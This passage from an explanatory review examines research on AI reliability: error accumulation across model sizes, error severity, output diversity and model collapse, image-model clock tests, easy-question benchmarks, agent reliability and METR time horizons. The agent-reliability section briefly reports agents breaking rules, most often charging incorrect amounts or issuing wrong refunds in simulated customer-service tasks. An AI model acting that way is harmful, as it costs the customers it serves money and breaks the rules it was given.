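Degradation exaggerates the contrast between small and large models because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. A model that starts at 97 percent can get only about 3 percent worse in relative terms, while one that starts at 14 percent could get more than 600 percent worse. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of errors to correct claims, have no such ceiling. On that scale, the rise over a FActScore answer is 0.72 for the smallest model, 1.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.65 for the largest. On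 LongFact++, it is 0.40, 1.00 and 1.14. Errors increase two to three times as steeply in the larger models, compared with the factor of 39 in the paper's abstract, and most of the difference between sizes occurs below 4 billion parameters.

Chakrabarti found a similar contrast in how often one unsupported claim followed another, using answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was unsupported 74 percent of the time after a supported claim and 80 percent after an unsupported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29 and 50 percent. Both rates fell, but the ratio between them rose from 1.08 to 1.71.

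These figures alone don't show that one mistake causes the next. Neighbouring claims are often about the same subject, and the model may know little about it. Biographies also tend to open with the best-known facts, so later claims may be harder to get right.

Chakrabarti tested the cause by changing how the models selected each token. Where a model's probabilities differed sharply from those of a larger model in the same family, the method made the disagreement more even across the possible next tokens without changing its average. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent, so many later errors can be avoided without retraining the model. But the method uses the larger model's probability for every candidate token, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge stored in the larger model.

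All the models in Chakrabarti's study answered without reasoning first. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes stopped causing later ones when Qwen3 models reasoned at each turn, though their task was simple addition. Reasoning might have the same effect in factual writing, but Chakrabarti did not test this.

### The share and the count of severe errors

A larger model can also make fewer severe errors even if a greater share of its errors are severe. For example, if a small model makes 400 errors in a thousand answers and 5 percent are severe, it makes 20 severe errors. If a larger model makes 100 errors in a thousand answers and 10 percent are severe, it makes only 10. Severe errors become rarer whenever total errors fall by a larger factor than the severe share rises. In this example, total errors fall by a factor of four while the severe share doubles.

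*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) studied the severity of errors made by 21 open models on 10,000 questions in eight fields, including law, biology and finance. Other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A score of 0.5 means a trivial slip, 2 a moderate error such as the wrong year for a major event, and 4 a major fabrication such as an invented statute.

Wang borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes:

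log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors of severity m or higher. With each additional point of severity, errors become ten times rarer if b is 1, but only about four times rarer if b is 0.6. A lower b therefore means severe errors make up a larger share of the total, though their number also depends on a.

In data validated by human raters, Wang found a correlation of −0.86 between size and b among 11 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Wang concluded that larger models have heavier severity tails. With the automated scores for 14 dense models, the correlation was −0.56. After Wang adjusted for the models' overall error rates, it shrank to −0.20, which chance could easily explain.

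The result also depends on the minimum severity above which Wang fits b, which is chosen separately for each model. When Wang set the minimum at 1.5 for every model, the correlation in the automated scores changed from −0.56 to +0.84. With a minimum of 0.5, it was +0.79. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small errors but a relatively higher fraction of catastrophic fabrications, so the slope depends on which severities are included.

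That explanation doesn't fit all the data. The two lowest slopes among the dense models, those of Gemma 2 27B and Seed-OSS 36B, exactly match the ones Wang obtained for these models with a minimum severity of 0.5, which includes even trivial slips. For most of the smaller models, the method used only more serious errors. The correlation therefore partly compares slopes measured over different ranges of severity, although it stays negative when any one model is left out.

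The study's leading example has the same problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral 14B both made errors on 58.6 percent of questions, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122, which implies that a much larger share of DeepSeek's errors were severe. Yet in Wang's table, the expected number of errors with a severity of 3 or more per million questions is 4,261 for DeepSeek and 4,260 for Ministral.

The same table suggests that severe errors become rarer with size:

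| Dense models | Errors of severity 3 or more, per million questions | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 billion parameters | about 14,000 to 63,000 | 5 to 16% |
| 24 to 36 billion parameters | about 3,500 to 6,800 | about 1% |

Both the count and the share are lower in the larger models, contrary to the study's conclusion about size. But these numbers are questionable, because the small models also appear to make fewer errors in total than the large ones, which is implausible. Wang scored each answer with two language models where possible, but the second often failed on the small models' answers. Only 95 of the 4,000 answers from Phi-3.5-mini, one of the small models, received both scores. The automated scores also overstate severity. In a pilot check of 100 answers, a human rater agreed with only about one in five of the scores of 3 or more.

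The study is more convincing on the difference between mild and severe errors. Three raters sorted 519 errors by type. Among the mildest, 71 percent were failures to retrieve a fact and none were fabrications. Among the more severe, 39 percent were fabrications. Because severe errors are often a different kind of mistake, reducing small factual slips may not reduce them. It remains unsettled whether severe errors become a larger share of all errors as models grow. Wang also did not test leading commercial models or models that specialise in reasoning.

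### Consistent and random errors

Errors also differ in whether they recur when a question is repeated. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds in *The Hot Mess of AI* by asking models each question at least 30 times. An error is consistent if the model always picks the same wrong answer and random if its answers vary.

For a task with only two outcomes, pass or fail, the split is simple. If a model passes with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, which divides into

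(1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the consistent error and the second is the random error. At p = 0.6, the total error of 0.40 consists of 0.16 consistent error and 0.24 random error, so 60 percent of it is random. At p = 0.9, the total is 0.10, and 90 percent of it is random. On a single task of this kind, the random share equals the success rate, so it rises as the model improves. Across a set of tasks, it does not have to rise, because the remaining failures may all come from tasks that the model never passes.

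Hägele and colleagues measured random and consistent errors on MMLU exam questions in Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They treated the questions on which the largest model reasoned longest as the hardest. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Random errors fell faster than consistent ones on easy questions, so they made up a smaller share of all errors. On the hardest questions, random errors fell more slowly and their share stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

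Rare errors on easy questions became less common as models in this family got larger. On hard questions, another relative measure got worse while overall performance improved.

The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, three commercial models from 2025. Errors were more random when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even across repeated attempts at the same task. A habit of always choosing the most typical answer would not explain why long attempts tended to fail in varied ways.

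Random errors are also easier to remove. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to difficult science questions, the random error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the consistent error stayed the same. Averaging ten answers would leave a tenth of the random error. This works for questions that can be asked again, but not for irreversible actions.

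### What comparisons of size can isolate

Models in one family usually share a design and are trained similarly, so differences between them mostly reflect size. Successive commercial models differ in many other ways, and developers rarely disclose the models' sizes. Families of open models are therefore the best way to study the effect of scale, but most of the families in these studies consist of small models. Chakrabarti measured changes with size only up to 32 billion parameters, as did Hägele and colleagues, and Wang's dense models stop at 36 billion. Li's comparison extends to 1.6 trillion parameters, but it mixes models from 19 developers and covers only factual recall.

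Li estimates that GPT-5.5 recalls facts as well as an open model with 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. If its size is in that range, it is roughly 50 to 500 times as large as the largest model in Chakrabarti's study. It can also reason before answering, which Chakrabarti's models did not do. A trend in how errors accumulate could continue, level off or reverse between those models and GPT-5.5.

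## How typical model outputs are, and what happens to rare and precise requests

Researchers measure the variety of a model's outputs by collecting many of them and comparing them with one another. Error rates don't show how typical the outputs are, because two models with the same error rate can differ greatly in variety.

### Predicted earnings and rewritten abstracts

*Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (Xie and Xie, 2025) argues that generative models are inherently prone to "regression toward the mean". (The Chinese Journal of Sociology accepted the article for publication in 2026 as *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar*.) Xie and Xie asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans from a long-running survey. When the prompt gave only a person's age, race and gender, the predictions varied much less than the real incomes. Adding the person's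 occupation, and then their income in five earlier years, brought the predictions' variation closer to that of the real incomes.

But good predictions should vary less than the truth. If c is what the prompt says about a person and Y is that person's income, the variance of income splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | c]) + E[Var(Y | c)]

The first part is the variance between the average incomes of people with different descriptions, and the second is the average variance among people with the same description. For example, in one of two equal-sized groups, half the people earn $20,000 and half earn $60,000. In the other, half earn $40,000 and half earn $80,000. The predictions with the smallest squared error are the group averages, $40,000 and $60,000, and their variance is a fifth of the variance in real incomes. Even a forecaster who knew both groups perfectly would make these predictions.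 Low variance in this test therefore comes partly from asking for a prediction.

In the second test, ChatGPT wrote versions of 2,000 scientific abstracts when given the paper's subject, its title, a summary, or the full abstract to refine. Xie and Xie measured how similar in meaning the texts in each set were. Only the refined abstracts were nearly as varied as the originals. This is better evidence of narrowing, because ChatGPT had to write something rather than make a best guess. But many papers share a subject, so many of the prompts were nearly identical, while each original abstract reported different research. The test didn't include abstracts that people wrote from the same prompts, so it can't separate the model's own narrowing from the effect of missing information.

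Xie and Xie think the narrowing is inevitable because a finite model must simplify endlessly varied people, and they say low temperatures make it worse. Their formula does show a real shortfall in variance in the earnings test. If ChatGPT had drawn each answer from the true range of incomes, more detailed prompts would have moved variance from the second part of the formula to the first without changing the total. Instead the total rose, so answers to the same description varied too little. Limited capacity could explain this, but so could post-training, the temperature or the word "predict".

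### Knowing a distribution and sampling from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) distinguished between some of these explanations. They asked GPT-4o 200 times, at a temperature of 1, for a random whole number between 1 and 100, and it chose 42 in 78 percent of the calls. When they told it to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A every time. Yet it gave the correct proportions when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer.

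The same thing happened when Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of real survey respondents and asked it to answer as each of them. For 57 of the 100 combinations of respondent and question they tested, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. Its pooled answers to 100 questions differed from the real survey results by a total variation distance of 0.46, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. The distance fell to 0.22 when they instead asked the model how the public would answer.

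The model therefore had information about the spread of opinion that its individual answers did not reflect. Raising the temperature would not have fixed this. For some of the artificial tasks, restoring a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that most general-purpose models describe human distributions more accurately than they reproduce them through repeated sampling. The main exceptions were models built to simulate human behaviour, one of which ranked second at sampling and last at describing.

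### Similar answers within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests with no single right answer, taken from real conversations with chatbots. They had 25 models answer each of 100 requests 50 times, at a temperature of 1 but with the least probable tokens excluded. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

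When a model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this is a weak comparison, because any two relevant answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They took answers from 43 of the original study's models and compared pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found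 that 61 percent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Of the 12 topics they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers. It is unclear how many people would choose a river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

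### Where variety is lost

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the variety of its data, so much of the narrowing should come from later training. Jang and colleagues tested this by asking three pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions to give answers in specified proportions. The pretrained models missed the target proportions by an average distance of about 0.2, while the tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen missed by 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. Pretraining Qwen further, mainly on code, did not increase the error.

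They also took the change that tuning made to the Qwen model's parameters and added different fractions of it to the pretrained model. The error rose from 0.20 with no tuning to 0.46 with the full change and 0.52 with 1.25 times the change. This is strong evidence that tuning causes the narrowing in these small models, although the pretrained ones did not sample accurately either.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of diversity through each stage of post-training by comparing versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. The table shows changes in the variety of meaning as percentages of the pretrained model's variety.

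| Version | Training on example answers | Training on preferences | Training on rewards | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (rewards only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The examples for Think came from only two other models, while those for Instruct came from a broader mix. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is why Think lost more variety at the first stage. However, they did not run a test that changed only the examples, and Instruct's training started from the Think model after its first stage.

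Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, which can differ in many ways, and was not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 percent of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83 percent on a test of following instructions. In story writing, variety fell by 63 percent in both Think and Instruct, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97 percent of the time. The stories became better as they became more alike, so typical output need not be mediocre.

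### Typicality bias and verbalized sampling

Preference training may narrow outputs because human raters favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and express it as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p₀(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r is the reward for answer y to request x, r_true is the answer's real usefulness, p₀ is its probability under the pretrained model, and ε is noise. If α is positive, raters give extra credit to more probable answers.

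Preference training usually maximises this reward while penalising departures from the pretrained model, with a penalty of strength β. The best solution is then

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, the exponential term is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on p₀ raised to the power γ. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, but on whole answers instead of single tokens. If α equals β, the effective temperature is 0.5, so the most common of several equally good jokes becomes even more common.

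Zhang and colleagues looked for typicality bias in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so part of this preference may be for better writing. The bias also can't explain all the narrowing, because Mistral's outputs narrowed even though its developers describe its tuning as training on examples without human-preference rewards.

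Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with their probabilities, instead of one joke. The model's most typical response to this request is a typical set of jokes, which contains more variety than the single most typical joke. In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary requests.

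They also tested verbalized sampling on poems by Tulu 3, a family of open models. After preference training, ordinary requests kept 24 percent of the pretrained model's variety, while verbalized sampling kept 67 percent. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the narrowing without changing the training, but they only tested removing written reasoning, not asking for several answers.

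Asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for ordinary requests, 2.93 for a plain list of five and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage in asking for probabilities over asking a model to list all the answers it could. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 93 percent when asked to list all the answers and 78 percent with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

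Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording individual requests, for example by telling the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers chatbots use to separate speakers in a conversation reduced the variety of answers, even at high temperatures.

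### Average creativity and the top tenth

If a model's responses vary less than people's, few of them may reach the top human creativity scores, even if the averages are the same. In Haase, Hanel and Pokutta's 2025 comparison, 0.28 percent of models' responses reached the top tenth of human scores. Less variety could explain that figure, but so could a low average.

If human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the top tenth starts at about 63. A model with the same mean but a standard deviation of 4.6 would reach that level 0.28 percent of the time. A model with a mean of 35 and the same standard deviation as people would reach it equally often. The first model would be reliably average and almost never do very badly, while the second would usually write worse than most people. The share of responses in the top tenth doesn't distinguish these two cases,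 which call for different remedies.

Saakyan and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 with published authors, who are skilled rather than average writers, and found that the models wrote creative expressions less often. Their comparison also used the models' drafts without asking for many alternatives and choosing the best. If each response had an independent 0.28 percent chance of reaching the top tenth, about 250 responses would give an even chance of at least one that did. Someone would still have to recognise it, and a model that keeps repeating the same idea would need far more responses.

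### Training on model output

Dubach's third reason for expecting a ceiling is that narrow outputs could make later models narrower still. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that when each model trains on the previous one's output, the tails of the original distribution gradually disappear, a process called model collapse. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) attributes this loss to a shortage of rare content in generated text.

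Rare cases can vanish even if no model favours typical ones. Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its data exactly, and its successor trains on only 1,000 of its outputs. A kind of case that occurs once in a thousand has a 37 percent chance of being absent from those outputs (0.999^1000), in which case no later model can learn it from them. A kind that occurs once in ten is practically certain to appear among them. Over many generations, though, common cases can disappear too. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that if researchers repeatedly fit a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, its variance shrinks to zero.

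This process depends on discarding the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models deteriorated when generated data replaced the original, but not when each generation's output was added to it. In the simple linear models they analysed, replacement adds about the same error in every generation. With accumulation, the newest output makes up 1/g of the data in generation g, so the squared error it adds shrinks as 1/g². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, so the error levels off.

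Keeping real data may not always prevent deterioration. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues that some deterioration persists with mixed data. It suggests that long-term stability may require fresh real data in every generation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when there is too little fresh data.

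The variety of the generated data also matters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had language models write 1,000 maths problems and trained three small models on them. Problems from ordinary requests lowered average accuracy on maths tests from 32.8 to 30.6 percent. Problems from a version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5 percent. This was a single round of training on small models, but it shows that generated data can improve a model as well as harm it.

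### Clocks, fractions and other precise pictures

Images offer a clear test of rare requests, because anyone can check whether a clock shows the right time. Watch advertisements almost always show ten past ten, so training data probably contain many more clocks at that time than at 2:35. Captions also seldom mention the time, which leaves a model with little evidence of what "2:35" should look like. When asked for 2:35, the model therefore copies the most typical clock rather than averaging all the clocks, which would blur the hands. Models also have well-known difficulty drawing full wine glasses, presumably because photographs usually show wine glasses partly filled.

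In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested four older open models (Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5). Less than 1 percent of the clocks the models drew had both hands within six degrees of the requested position, which is one minute for the minute hand. When asked for a fraction of a round object, such as a pizza, the models were accurate only about 20 percent of the time and often drew the whole object. Güzelant and colleagues cite similar problems with exact numbers of objects, which have led other researchers to build dedicated counting methods.

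Newer models do much better. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested 52 image models in October 2026, asking each for pictures of three clocks. When the prompt named no time, all three clocks showed about 10:10 in 67 percent of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, allowing the minute hand to be off by up to five minutes.

| Request to the 20 current models | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
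|---|---|---|
| No time given | no target | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hand positions in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawing of the dials (18 models) | 75% | 2% |

When the prompt gave the times in digits, 43 percent of individual clocks were correct. If each clock had succeeded or failed independently at that rate, 8 percent of the pictures would have had three correct clocks. The actual figure was 34 percent because some models nearly always succeeded while others nearly always failed. OpenAI's GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly from text alone. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10, whether the prompt gave the time in digits, described the hands or named no time at all.

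At least one of those three models can draw other times. When Cazzaniga attached the drawing, MAI Image 2.5 got all three clocks right in all nine of its pictures. Tests with ordinary prompts measure a model's default behaviour, which matters because most people use such prompts, but they don't show the limit of what the model can produce. Where a better prompt fails, further training may work. Güzelant and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest of their four models, to take the angles of the hands as numbers, and its accuracy on clocks rose from below 1 percent to between 63 and 78 percent, depending on who or what read the time.

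## Repeated tests of released models

Researchers can also test released models repeatedly and give each new release the same tasks as its predecessors. These tests can show whether leading models still fail at easy tasks and whether newer models fail less often.

### Easy questions asked sixteen times

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 prompts, which test 20 basic abilities, such as counting objects, adding small numbers and following formatting rules. One prompt includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question, called the seed, and three close variants.

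Under the main score, family pass^4, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, so a single mistake in 16 answers means failure (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but passed 85.8 percent of families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, passing 92.4 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent. The weakest model passed 18.6 percent.

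Independent errors would have produced a much larger drop. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single attempts. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, it would have passed about 70 percent of families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). The same calculation gives 52 to 72 percent for models with single-attempt scores between 96 and 98 percent. All five models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated in certain families.

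A rough calculation shows how concentrated the mistakes were. GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers 2.2 percent of the time and failed 7.6 percent of families. If all its mistakes fell within those families, it was wrong there about 29 percent of the time (2.2/7.6) and never wrong elsewhere, rather than having a small chance of failure on every easy question. The failed families were still within the model's ability, because all five leaders scored 100 percent on family pass@4, the corresponding measure of whether a model can succeed given several tries.

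These rates come from questions selected because models had failed them, so they do not describe easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from early to mid-2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if the failure seemed absurd for such a capable system. That gave the models 20 chances to fail each candidate. If each model had failed independently once in a thousand attempts on every question, about 2 percent of the candidates would still have met the first requirement (1 − 0.999^20). Even very reliable models can therefore fail enough questions to fill a test if the pool of candidates is large enough.

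According to Faisal, human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8 percent on a single attempt, although at least three of four answered each seed correctly. The best models therefore made fewer mistakes per attempt than the raters, on questions chosen because models had failed them. The human score covers only single attempts, so it doesn't show whether people would have passed more families, because people who misread one picture may also misread its variants.

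Kelly and colleagues classed 73 percent of wrong answers as failures of visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31 percent of wrong answers involved misjudged positions, directions or paths, and 23 percent involved miscounted objects. Pictures appeared in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58 percent, so the models did worse on them than on text, though the large number of picture prompts explains much of the 73 percent. Letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols, perhaps because further reasoning cannot recover a detail that a model misread at the start.

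### Two years of releases

Judging whether reliability is improving requires comparing models released at different times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of agent tasks. The first was GAIA, which has 165 research tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings or issues refunds for simulated airline customers.

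The Princeton researchers divided reliability into four dimensions:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- *Robustness* is whether performance holds up when the wording of a request changes, a tool fails or data arrive in a different format.
- *Predictability* is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results.
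- *Safety* is how often an agent breaks a rule, such as charging the wrong amount, and how much harm results.

They ran each task five times, had another model rephrase the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail with 20 percent probability. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

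Some dimensions improved more than others. Newer models estimated their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common was an incorrect charge or refund. But even the newest models often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another. They also tended to take similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

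Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but often less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and therefore varies more between runs. That may be true, but a model can also become less consistent because it sometimes succeeds at tasks it used to fail every time.

The formula for consistency of outcomes allows this. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, its score on that task is

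(2p − 1)²

The researchers average this over all the tasks, using the share of the five runs that succeeded as the estimate of p.

| Chance of success per run | Outcome consistency | Chance of five successes in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 3% |
| 80% | 36% | 33% |
| 90% | 64% | 59% |
| 99% | 96% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that always fails a task is perfectly consistent on it. As the model learns the task, its consistency falls to zero and then rises again, while its chance of succeeding on every run keeps rising. Suppose an old model always solves 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60. A new model always solves 70, solves another 20 on 80 percent of runs, and never solves the last 10. Consistency falls from 100 to 87 percent, but the expected number of tasks solved in all five of five runs rises from 40 to about 77.

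Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to separate reliability from accuracy. An agent that fails predictably can be easier to manage than one that fails at random, since its operator knows which tasks to withhold. But someone who wants to know how often a task will go wrong needs the last column of the table, where the figures can improve a lot while the consistency score stays flat.

The way the researchers combine the measures also affects the trend. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and consistency is itself the average of three parts. Reaching the same outcome in repeated runs therefore counts for only a ninth of the total. Taking similar steps counts for another ninth, although a customer may not care in what order an agent looked things up. Tolerance of tool failures and tolerance of format changes together count for two-ninths,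 and most models already scored close to the maximum on both, which left little room for gains. Safety improved markedly, but Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the total and report it separately so that good average behaviour cannot hide a rare disaster.

Temperature may matter too. The researchers set it to zero where they could, so that differences between runs would come from sources such as tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Reasoning models do not offer that setting and ran at their developers' defaults, so some of the variation in these newer models may come from random sampling. Reasoning models were still generally more reliable than the others, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

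None of this overturns the finding that agents often fail tasks they can do, because outcome consistency was low on its own, before any averaging with other measures. It does weaken the broader claim that reliability has barely improved. That claim depends on a composite score, two sets of tasks and one scaffold for each set. (A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.)

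Faulty tests can also make errors look permanent. Rabanser and colleagues started from a version of τ-bench with 50 airline tasks. Earlier research had found mistakes in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When they removed those tasks, accuracy rose for all the models, and calibration improved because confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong. On the original test, even a flawless agent would have scored below 100 percent, so scores would have stopped rising before they reached 100 as agents improved.

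Five runs of 26 tasks are also too few to detect very rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues contrast AI testing with aviation, where the US regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target still allows some errors, but a test of this size could not show that an agent meets it.

### The length of tasks

A test can also become too easy to show further progress. The evaluator METR delays this problem by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete instead of its score on a fixed set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Skilled people attempt each task first, and their times determine its length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's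 length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Progress on this measure has sped up, since Cotra (2026) put the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at a little over six months in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

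In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the older set contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. The estimates had also become more sensitive to the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The exact doubling time is therefore less certain than the direction of change.

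Success half the time is a low standard for most work. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists the figures for two of the models below. All the figures are the ones METR first published, before the correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
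| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

The gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons grew across these three models, all from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks twice as long as GPT-5 could at 50 percent success, but hardly longer ones at 80 percent. Over the whole series of models, however, METR describes the two trends as "very similar". If both horizons double equally fast, the ratio between them stays the same, and the 80 percent horizon reaches any given task length a fixed time after the 50 percent horizon does. With GPT-5's ratio and a doubling time of 3.6 months, that delay would be about nine months. Neither pattern suggests that the gap is closing, but the 80 percent horizon rises in both.

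METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The figures below are therefore extrapolated from the 27-hour horizon. The first row uses the constant failure rate that Ord assumed. The other two use an S-shaped curve plotted against the logarithm of task length, with the slope implied by one of the models above.

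| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Curve with GPT-5's slope | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes |
| Curve with Claude Opus 4.5's slope | 2.5 hours | 38 seconds |

The estimates at 80 percent differ by a factor of about three and a half, and those at 99 percent by a factor of nearly 40. A model with the same headline figure could be trusted with a 20-minute job or only with a brief command. All three curves also approach 100 percent success as tasks get shorter, so they could not reveal a small failure rate independent of task length.

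GPT-5's failures clustered by task, as failures did on DeepMind's easy questions. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had independently had a 50 percent chance of success, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2 percent of tasks. A 50 percent horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50 percent chance of success on every task of that length.

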